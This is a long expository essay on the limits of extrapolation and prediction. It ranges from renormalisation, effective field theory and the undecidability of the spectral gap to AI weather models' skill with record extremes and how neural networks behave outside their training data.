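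Different materials can follow the same large-scale law, which physicists call universality. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the gap between their densities shrinks roughly as the cube root of the number of degrees remaining. The magnetisation of some magnets follows the same rule. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, describe the standard explanation, called renormalisation. Physicists repeatedly replace a description of a material with a coarser one, for example by treating each pair of neighbouring atoms as a single unit. Different materials can end up at the same fixed point, a description that further steps leave unchanged, and they then behave alike on large scales. Physicists can therefore predict a fluid's large-scale behaviour from measurements of a magnet if both lead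 to the same fixed point.

### An error estimate with an energy in it

Effective field theory turns the separation of scales into a number. Physicists list every term that the known particles and symmetries allow, and sort the terms by how quickly they grow with energy. Let *E* be the energy of a process and Λ the theory's breakdown scale, which is the energy at which it stops being valid. If the first omitted term is of order *n*, the relative error is about

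(*E*/Λ)ⁿ.

At a tenth of the breakdown scale, the error is about 1 percent when *n* is 2 and 0.01 percent when *n* is 4. Near the breakdown scale, all the omitted terms matter, and including a few of them doesn't help, much as a Taylor series fails at the nearest singularity.

Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of the weak force shows how this works. In it, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at a single point. One constant, 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV squared, sets the rate of such decays. (One GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of a proton.) Multiplying the constant by the square of an energy gives a pure number, which measures how strongly particles interact at that energy. At 1 GeV the number is about 0.00001, so the force is weak, but the number reaches 1 at 293 GeV. Somewhere around that energy, the theory starts to give probabilities greater than one, which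 is impossible.

So measurements of neutron decay, which releases about 0.001 GeV, were enough to show that Fermi's theory must fail by a few hundred GeV. It fails at a lower energy than that because the decay involves another particle, the W boson, rather than happening at a single point. Physicists at CERN discovered this boson in 1983, and its mass is 80 GeV. Fermi's constant is proportional to *g*²/*M*², where *M* is the boson's mass and *g* measures how strongly it interacts with other particles. Low-energy measurements determine only this ratio, so a heavier boson with stronger interactions would give almost the same decays.

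With 80 GeV as the breakdown scale and *n* = 2, the error is about two parts in a million for muon decay, which releases 0.1 GeV. The error rises to 1 percent at 8 GeV and 25 percent at 40 GeV. Someone who had measured Fermi's constant in neutron decay could therefore have used it at thousands of times the energy with an error of about 1 percent.

This looks more like a law of extrapolation than most of the earlier candidates, because it gives a number, the energy is known beforehand, and Fermi's theory itself implies an upper limit on its reach. But the estimate assumes that the list of terms is complete, so it would not have predicted either of two discoveries that Fermi's original theory did not include. The theory had mirror symmetry, which Wu's result contradicted at an energy far below 80 GeV. In 1973, physicists at CERN also found weak collisions in which no electric charge passes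 between the particles. These are about as strong as the ones in Fermi's theory but had no visible effect in ordinary radioactive decays.

### Parameters that the data leave open

Fermi's constant combines two quantities that matter separately only at high energies. Machta and colleagues found something similar in many other models, including those of radioactive decay and cell signalling. They calculated the Fisher information in the data about different combinations of parameters. In each model, a few "stiff" combinations govern most of what the data show, and each further combination matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Estimating the least important combination they plotted would take about ten billion times as much data as the most important one.

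Physicists call a model "sloppy" when many combinations of its parameters hardly affect its predictions. Sloppiness helps explain why a model with many poorly known parameters can still predict well, because most of the uncertainty lies in those combinations.

Whether a combination of parameters matters depends on what people measure. Machta and colleagues also studied a 13-parameter model of a magnet on a 64-by-64 grid of atoms. As they hid more atoms, two combinations remained easy to measure, one linked to temperature and the other to the magnetic field, while the rest became much harder to measure. In a model of a cell, the hierarchy among combinations would disappear if an experiment measured each parameter separately.

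A combination of parameters that barely affects the data in one regime can also become important in another. Suppose a radioactive sample contains either one isotope with a half-life of 10 hours or a mixture of two, with half-lives of 8 and 13.3 hours, that start out equally active. After one hour, the two predicted activities differ by only 0.015 percent, so most detectors would miss the difference. After 100 hours, the mixture is almost three times as active as the single isotope. The early data depend mainly on the average decay rate, which is the stiff combination, and very little on the difference between the two rates, which is a sloppy combination that dominates later.

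### Predicting across a phase transition

Iron can stay magnetised on its own below 770 °C but not above. Someone who measures this magnetisation between 800 and 1,000 °C gets zero. An analytic function that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere, so an analytic fit to these data would predict zero at room temperature too. But the true magnetisation rises steeply as the iron cools below 770 °C. The curve is not analytic at that temperature, so data from above it do not determine the magnetisation below it.

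*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) avoids this problem by instead fitting a quantity that stays smooth through the transition. For a magnet, it uses the free energy, which depends on the temperature *T* and the magnetisation *m*. The magnet settles at the value of *m* where the free energy is lowest.

In their example, the free energy contains a term proportional to (1 − 1.5/*T*)*m*² and a positive term proportional to *m*⁴. The bracketed factor is 0.5 at *T* = 3 and 0.25 at *T* = 2, so the free energy is lowest at *m* = 0. The factor reaches zero at *T* = 1.5 and −0.5 at *T* = 1, where the free energy is lowest at *m* = 0.67 and *m* = −0.67. The training data cover only temperatures from 2 to 3, so they include no magnetised states, but they do reflect the steady fall in this factor that leads to magnetisation below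 *T* = 1.5.

Wei and colleagues tested polynomials, two related methods and neural networks on five systems. The table gives the average error beyond the training region, as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values there.

| System | Source of data | Polynomial | Standard neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | Formula | 7.8% | 28.8% |
| Mixture of two liquids | Formula | 2.4% | 36.5% |
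| Electron in a vibrating crystal | Simulation | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| Fluid heated from below | Simulation | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Superconductor | Measurements | 11.9% | 23.1% |

The polynomials located the transition to within 5 percent in the first four systems, while the networks were off by 11 to 34 percent. The network's low error for the fluid is partly luck. The network happened to predict almost no change, and a fluid too cool to circulate has the same temperature profile however weakly it is heated.

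They also derived a limit on the error that needs no measurements from the unseen phase. If the true function and the fit are both polynomials up to some degree, so is the difference between them. The limit comes from calculating which polynomial of that kind grows most between the training and test regions. For example, if the true function and the fit are both straight lines and the training inputs run from −1 to 1, the mean squared error between 2 and 4 is at most 29 times the error in the training region. Between 9 and 11, it is at most 302 times the training error. In all five systems, the calculated limit stayed above the actual increase in error, and both tended to grow as a power of the distance from the transition.

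The limit depends on choosing the right class of functions, and only the magnet's free energy belonged exactly to that class. For the electron, Wei and colleagues set the degree to four in advance because that is the lowest degree that allows the change known to happen at the transition. A physicist studying an unknown phase could not make that choice as safely. The magnet data also included free energies at magnetisations that a real magnet would not adopt by itself. All five transitions are gradual, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work for an abrupt one such as freezing.

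### Materials that change at an unpredictable size

Physicists also extrapolate from small samples to large ones, for example by simulating a few hundred atoms to learn about a visible piece of material. They may look for the spectral gap, which is the energy needed to raise a material from its lowest-energy state to the next one. In a gapped material this energy stays above some positive minimum as the sample grows, while in a gapless one the possible energies merge into a continuous range.

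Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no general method can tell which materials have a spectral gap, even with a complete description of how the atoms interact. They designed materials on a square grid in which each atom affects only its neighbours, by the same rules everywhere. The proof links the gap to a computer program.

1. The lowest-energy state contains a record of the program running.
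2. A pattern of tiles produces squares of many sizes, and each square holds a copy of the program with as much time and memory as its size allows.
3. If the program stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy.
4. In a large enough sample, these contributions add up and open a gap. If the program never stops, the material is gapless.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, so none can determine whether these materials have a gap. A sample may look gapless at every size tested and then suddenly develop a gap at a larger one. No general method can calculate that size. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from finite sizes "must fail in general".

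In *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions*, Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015) constructed grids whose lowest-energy state is ordinary and non-quantum up to a certain size and highly entangled beyond it. In one, each atom has seven possible states, and the grid's rules force repeating patterns with periods of 3, 4 and 7. These patterns line up once every 84 places, the smallest number divisible by all three. The rules add energy where they line up, so the lowest-energy state changes when the grid has more than 84 atoms per side. The spectral gap stays constant up to that point, so measuring it on smaller grids would not reveal the coming change.

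| Possible states of each atom | Atoms per side at the change |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | 33 million |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ |

The last two grids contain a "busy beaver", the program of a given size that runs longest before stopping. If the atoms were 0.3 nanometres apart, a sheet of the nine-state material would change once it was about a centimetre wide. The ten-state material would never change in practice, because the universe is far too small to hold a large enough sheet.

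Watson and colleagues showed that renormalisation doesn't get around this problem. They proved that a computer can efficiently carry out each coarsening step for the materials of Cubitt and colleagues, but no general method can predict which fixed point the steps lead to. Two materials can stay almost identical for an uncomputably large number of steps and then diverge. Even exact knowledge of the starting point is therefore not always enough to predict the outcome, unlike in a chaotic system, where better measurements of the starting point extend the forecast.

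*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) shows that one finite test can settle a question about a material at every larger size, though it may be impossible to determine how large the test must be. The question is whether all the interactions in the material can be at their lowest energy at once. For each number of possible states per atom, there is a grid size such that any material that can do this at that size can do it at all sizes. But no algorithm can calculate the required size for every number of states. For some numbers of states, the standard axioms of mathematics imply that such a size exists but are not enough to prove that any particular size is large enough.

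### How artificial are these materials?

Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". Each atom needs an enormous number of possible states, and they did not know whether the results would still hold if the interactions changed slightly.

A later, one-dimensional version of the undecidability result can fail under small errors. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) found that this version relies on two energies cancelling exactly. The energy left over depends on whether the program stops, but it is smaller than 1 divided by 2 to the power 2ʷ, where *w* is the number of atoms in a segment of the chain. For nine atoms, this is already below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Any small error in the cancellation therefore hides whether a long-running program stops, and a computer can determine whether there is a gap by checking chains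 up to a fixed length. By their formula, if the error were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, checking chains of up to nine atoms would be enough.

Although their rules involve four atoms at a time, the grids of Bausch and colleagues are more robust. They need no finely tuned energies and still change at a certain size when the disturbances are weak enough and the temperature is low enough. A sudden change at an unexpected size therefore seems physically possible, but a change at an uncomputable size is a less credible prediction about real materials, because they always have imperfections.

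Even natural materials can give misleading results at the sizes people can simulate. The kagome magnet has atoms arranged in triangles that share corners, so neighbouring atoms cannot all point in opposite directions. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence of a gap, but simulations on infinitely long cylinders in 2017 found signs that there is none, as Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) recount in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*. They developed a method that calculates guaranteed upper limits on the gap of an infinite material, and proved that no general method can produce lower limits that approach the true value. They showed that the kagome magnet's gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring atoms, but whether it is zero is still unknown.

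## What do AI weather forecasts show?

Better measurements of today's weather extend how far ahead forecasts can reach, but each improvement adds less, even for a forecaster who knew the laws of physics exactly. Separately, learned weather models can fail when a storm or heatwave is stronger than any in their training data. A physics-based model may forecast such a storm well several days ahead, but it can't predict whether a given day next month will be rainy.

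### How far ahead chaos allows

A system is chaotic if small errors in its starting state grow exponentially. If the growth rate is λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, an initial error ε grows to ε × e^(λ*t*) after a time *t*. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that its users can tolerate, Δ. Solving for that time gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, found that small errors in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, double about once a day, which is a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69, per day. If the tolerated error is 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast horizon is ln(1,000)/0.69, or ten days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds 3.3 days, so by this formula, accurate enough measurements could extend a forecast to any length.

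Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is too optimistic for the atmosphere, which contains motion on many scales. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to larger features. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres across to those 2,000 kilometres across, and each halving of the sizes shortens this time by a third. The table shows how long a forecast of the 2,000-kilometre features lasts if the measurements leave errors only in features of a given size.

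| Size of the features with errors | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5.0 days |
| 500 km | 8.3 days |
| 250 km | 10.6 days |
| 2 km | 14.7 days |
| 2 m | 15.0 days |

The horizon in days is the sum 5 + 3.3 + 2.2 and so on, which never exceeds 15. Shrinking the errors from two kilometres across to two metres across adds only about six hours to the horizon.

These numbers are invented, but Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, show the same pattern in two physics-based models. The smallest initial errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further gained little. They call this pattern, in which smaller errors grow faster, the butterfly effect. In simpler chaotic systems, small errors of every size grow at the same rate.

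### Two supposed limits

Before neural networks, one way to forecast from past data was to search the records for a day that resembled today and assume the same weather would follow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 1994 estimate by the meteorologist Huug van den Dool that the method would need about 10³⁰ years of records. A rough calculation shows how such numbers arise. If today's weather has 30 independent features, and a past day has a one-in-ten chance of matching each of them, only one day in 10³⁰ matches them all.

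Current AI models train on about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures of accuracy. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest several reasons the estimate was so far off. A neural network doesn't need a matching day, because it fits a smooth rule for how the weather changes over a few hours. It can also apply what it learns from a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere. Its training data also leave out the small, fast motions that make errors grow quickly. The estimate described only one method of learning, so it would have failed the first test for a law, which is that it holds for all learners.

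Vonich and Hakim trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later simulations raised the estimate to about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The limit also depends on what is being forecast. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure applies to large-scale pressure patterns about five kilometres up. Once a tropical cyclone has reached its peak, forecasts of its intensity lose their skill within one to three days.

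Vonich and Hakim appear to have doubled the two-week limit. They started GraphCast from the recorded weather on a date in 2020, then adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the forecast's error. They repeated this hundreds of times for each date, matching longer and longer periods of recorded weather. Across 732 starting times, the error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average. For 61 of those, they matched the following 32 days. The resulting forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days, by the usual standard of a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average. They still had detectable skill at 33 days.

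These are hindcasts, which use the following month's weather to choose the starting conditions, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit them the way it limits a real forecast. Chaos makes it easier to fit the starting conditions to that later weather, because tiny changes in them can greatly change the model's output.

Vonich and Hakim argue that many of the adjustments correct real errors in the recorded weather. The adjustments are about as large as typical errors in such records, and their average is physically sensible, strengthening the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics. But if they only corrected the records, other models should benefit about as much as GraphCast. The adjusted starting conditions reduced the error at four days by 62 percent in GraphCast but by 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the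 adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but much of GraphCast's improvement probably comes from compensating for its own errors. When Vonich and Hakim applied only the average adjustment, the part a forecaster could reuse on a new date, the error fell by one to two percent.

GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from some starting conditions, but nobody knows how to find those conditions in time to make a forecast.

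### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the past. Each network received the state of the atmosphere on one day and predicted its state 24 hours earlier. Repeating this step took the prediction further back. The networks learned from 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their predictions kept useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a forecasting network of the same design.

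Running the equations of physics backwards doesn't work nearly as well. Heat spreads from warm air to cold and friction slows the wind, so different earlier states end up almost alike. Reversing the equations pulls those states apart again and magnifies small errors. In Lorenz's 1963 three-variable model, errors grow 16 times as fast backwards as forwards. In a larger model with both slow and fast variables, the backward simulation became unstable almost immediately.

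Skilful prediction of the past doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics. The law restricts what can happen, but doesn't stop anyone from working out what happened earlier. Someone who finds a lukewarm cup of coffee can infer that it was hotter half an hour ago without moving any heat back into the cup. The network makes a similar inference by learning which states tend to come before which others and estimating the earlier state that best fits the present one.

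ERA5 makes the past easier to predict because it omits the smallest and fastest motions, where the strongest irreversible mixing occurs. Some irreversibility remains in the data, so the past was still harder to predict than the future. The difference was largest in the tropics, where rising moist air and the heat it releases make the atmosphere less reversible.

The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, whether predicting the future or the past, since tiny errors grew no faster than larger ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute all of these results to coarse-graining, or leaving small scales, fast changes or whole variables out of the training data. They tested this explanation on a system of equations devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of the same design, some to predict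 the future and some the past, on versions of the data that varied in completeness.

Networks that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well, predicted the past and showed no butterfly effect. Networks that received all the variables at the shortest time interval behaved like the equations. Their backward predictions diverged, small errors grew very rapidly, and their forecasts of the slow variables had errors about seven times as large as those of the first group. A tiny error in the slow variables grew tenfold in about half a day of simulated weather in the complete system, but took about four days to do so in the network trained on sparse data.

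The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. As the model's time step shrank from 24 hours to one hour, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of this drop may come from accumulated errors, because a model with one-hour steps feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often. In Lorenz's system, however, networks trained on the slow variables alone kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so step length can't be the whole explanation.

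Leaving out the small scales helps because a network can learn their average effect on the large scales without learning how they magnify errors. Leaving them out doesn't make the real atmosphere any less sensitive to them. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large weather systems, in which case the atmosphere would be more predictable than Lorenz thought. GraphCast's forecasts alone can't confirm or rule this out, because its training data leave out most small-scale motions.

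### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can test how a learned model handles an unprecedented event by removing similar events from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this for tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records. Meteorologists rate tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres.

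The study trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version left out every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. A second version left out a random quarter that contained no such storms, to check whether the smaller amount of data could explain the results. A third version used all the data, and two more each left out the strong storms of a single ocean region. There were five copies of each version, for a total of 25 models.

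The researchers tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the versions trained on strong storms fell below 970, while every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 for all five days. When they started that version from storms already below 988, it predicted that the storms would weaken. It forecast ordinary weather about as accurately as the other versions, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

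The reduced training data did contain pressures this low, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help the model forecast tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms outside the tropics, while heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones.

Training on strong tropical cyclones in other oceans did help. The version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, and on 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the version trained on everything. The version without strong North Atlantic storms also transferred some of what it had learned from other oceans. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that GraphCast predicted Dubai's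 unprecedented 2024 rain well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions. One storm is weak evidence, but it fits the cyclone results.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested existing models on a much larger set of events. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed at a point on land passed the most extreme value for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could set many of them.

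Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and another AI model, Fuxi, forecast temperature better at most lead times than HRES, the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than every AI model at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were the same.

The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin of the record, as if forecasts for each place were softly capped near its old extreme. The models had trained on many of these temperatures, but not in the same place and season. For example, a record temperature for Siberia in spring is ordinary for Spain in summer. Learning from other regions helped the models with cyclones and perhaps with Dubai's rain, but it evidently has limits.

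Testing only on extremes that happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

### Newer models and generated storms

GraphCast and Fuxi each give a single forecast, while probabilistic models generate many possible forecasts from the same starting point. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's team suspects probabilistic models have similar trouble extrapolating.

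*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best model, FGN, forecast a storm's location better than the European Centre's physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms that could be compared in 2025. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium range, while the physics-based system's average error stayed below 10 percent. FGN did reproduce the link between strong winds and low pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

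These results weaken the claim that AI models are bad at forecasting extremes in general. They provide less evidence about extrapolation, because the models' training data included strong cyclones.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on extreme storms withheld from its training data. The model, StormGen, takes the first hours of rain in a storm and generates possible versions of the rest. It was trained on rainfall over southeast Texas after removing the 96 stretches of data with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. This share did not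 fall systematically for more severe storms.

For Hurricane Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain and generated 64 continuations. Their median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 millimetres, compared with a reference figure of 168. So StormGen can predict beyond its training range, but it overestimated the rain in this case, and it tends to make storms longer and wetter than real ones.

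StormGen also had an advantage over FourCastNet because the researchers set it to generate an extreme storm each time. A forecaster needs to know whether a storm that is now forming will become extreme, but StormGen only shows what the storm might look like if it did. Tsao and colleagues therefore present the results as scenarios for testing flood defences. The results show that a neural network can produce realistic storms outside its training range, but not that it can predict when one will occur.

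### A law or a choice?

A general law of prediction would have to limit HRES as well, yet HRES did better than the AI models on the same records. It did so without better information about the weather at the start, since the AI models' starting data drew on observations from up to nine hours after the start time, compared with three hours for HRES.

But HRES contains equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which came from physics rather than from 40 years of weather maps. In terms of the data processing inequality, its built-in assumptions contain more information than a learned model's do. Its success shows that people can forecast these events, but not that a model could learn to do so from weaker events alone.

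Data on weak storms fit both a rule that lets storms keep strengthening and a rule that stops them at 988 hectopascals, just as the same observations fit both green and grue. FourCastNet behaved as if it had learned something close to the second rule. The same equations govern weak and strong storms, so a model biased toward such equations might have learned the first rule from the same data. Sun and colleagues trained only one network design, so their results don't rule this out.

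Many AI weather models learn by minimising the average squared error, which explains some of the failure but is probably not the main cause. The best forecast by that measure is the mean of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 38 and 42 degrees are equally likely, the best forecast is 40, which is two degrees too low when the record-breaking 42 occurs. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore underestimate records. But this effect should be small a day or two ahead, when few outcomes are still possible, and the AI models lagged furthest behind HRES at short range.

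The training data also contribute, because tropical cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5 itself. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and another model, GenCast, produced winds close to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger winds. A model's design and training objective also seem to matter. FourCastNet 3, a newer relative of the model that Sun and colleagues used, had a smaller average error in peak winds than GenCast for about the first six days, although both had trained only on ERA5.

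Building more physics into a model may not be enough to make it forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. Near the centre of a strong tropical cyclone, the pressure and the wind should balance in a particular way. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance about equally whether or not its training data included strong storms, but it forecast the storms' intensity far better when they were included. Another remedy, giving rare storms more weight in training, can't help when the data contain none.

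Sun and colleagues see more promise in adding extreme storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data. Zhang and colleagues list this as one of several promising approaches, along with hybrids of AI and physics-based models. An AI model trained this way would learn from storms that have never happened, and its forecasts of such storms would depend on how realistic the simulations are. Physics-based models use approximate rules for clouds and other processes too small to simulate directly, and scientists tune many of these rules to past observations. In a storm that behaves unlike those observations, a physics-based model would be extrapolating too.

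## How do neural networks behave outside their training data?

The AI weather models' predictions of record temperatures mostly erred towards values in their training data. Smaller networks also fail in regular ways, and researchers have found the cause in some of them.

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend. A network with one input adds up many such bends. For example, this one has three units and imitates a sine wave between −π and π:

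*f*(*x*) = −(2/π) ReLU(*x* + π) + (4/π) ReLU(*x* + π/2) − (4/π) ReLU(*x* − π/2).

The output falls from 0 at −π to −1 at −π/2, climbs to 1 at π/2 and returns to 0 at π. It stays within 0.21 of the sine over this range. But the last bend is at π/2, so beyond π the output keeps falling in a straight line, to −2 at 2π and −4 at 3π, while the sine is 0 at both points. Extra units would improve the fit between −π and π, but there are no data outside that range to show where more bends should go.

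Any ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line in any direction away from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the data end. When they trained networks on various curves and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond the training range, the lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the slope settles to a constant along any direction from the origin.

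These networks therefore fail to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines. They can extrapolate a linear rule if the training data cover every direction, but may fail if one input never varies. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

Networks with other units fail differently. Networks of S-shaped tanh units extrapolated the tanh function itself when the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic in a two-layer network but failed in a four-layer one, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Building the right nonlinear step into the network helped most. For example, one way to find the shortest route to a junction on a map is to add the distance so far to each neighbouring junction and the length of the road from there, take the minimum of these sums, and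 repeat the process across the map. A network that already takes minimums has to learn only the addition, which is linear, and can then handle larger maps than it trained on.

### A default answer

Image classifiers tend to make more cautious predictions outside their training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. As the images became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards the best constant guess, which is the prediction that would minimise training error if the model had to give the same output for every input. For ten equally common digits, that means giving each a probability of 10 percent. The same trend appeared in eight datasets of images and text.

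Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights respond most strongly to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar image contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. This does not contradict the straight-line behavior of ReLU networks, which appears as an input grows without limit, because the pixel values of an unfamiliar photograph stay within the usual range.

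The drift can be useful. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes earns one point for a right answer, loses four for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. A blind guess averages −3.5 points, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict these points, and the networks tended to abstain on unfamiliar images.

They also found exceptions, such as images altered to fool a network. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. It was usually less certain about the clothing, but it still labelled some items as digits with high confidence. So high confidence doesn't show that an input is familiar, even though a drop in confidence is evidence that it is unfamiliar.

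### Two rules, one set of measurements

In May 2026 Aguilar and colleagues calculated how often any method can choose correctly between two rules that nearly agree on the training data. Suppose the rules differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) across the training range, and there are *n* measurements with random errors of typical size σ. Then for at least one of the rules, the chance of choosing correctly is at most

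Φ(√*n* × ε / 2σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*.

Between −π and π, the sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by about 0.0016. From a thousand measurements with errors of 0.1, no method can identify which function produced the data more than 60 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. With a hundred thousand measurements, that limit rises to over 99 percent.

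The formula also implies a minimum error for predictions. At 3π the two rules differ by 796, so any prediction is wrong by at least 398 under one of them. With the thousand measurements, every method has at least a 40 percent chance of being that far off under one of them. This argument needs only two rules, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all conceivable ones. Both rules are smooth, so assuming smoothness doesn't exclude either.

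The same study trained a network on noise-free values of the sine. The formula sets no limit in this case, because exact data are enough to distinguish the two functions. The network still had an average error of 156 percent between π and 3π. With sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x*, the same network's error fell to 0.3 percent, and an ordinary least-squares fit had no error. The pair traces a circle as *x* increases, so every new input lands on a point that the training data already cover.

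This is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the new inputs is the answer. A test on real planets is more convincing. Kepler's third law says that the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is 1.5 times the logarithm of its distance from its star, minus half the logarithm of the star's mass, plus a constant. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets that orbit further out.

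| Inputs | Method | Error on inner planets | Error on outer planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Logarithms of both | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Logarithms of both | Linear fit | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The linear fit recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to Kepler's 1.5 and −0.5. The network received the same logarithms but failed to extrapolate, because nothing in its design made it continue the straight line. The right transformation is therefore not enough, and the method must also extrapolate correctly from the transformed data.

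A partly correct transformation of the inputs can be worse than none. In an artificial problem with four repeating inputs, transforming only some of them correctly gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 when none were transformed.

### Balls that change speed

Extrapolation should be easier when the rule is simple and the data are plentiful. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated videos of coloured balls. In the simplest videos, one ball moves at constant speed. In others, two balls collide or one falls under gravity. All the balls have the same density, so larger balls are heavier. The models saw the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

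After training on three million videos, the largest model in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 for a single ball at familiar sizes and speeds, nearly as low as the 0.010 error from measuring the original videos. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, its error was 0.427. Larger models and more data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358, as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos.

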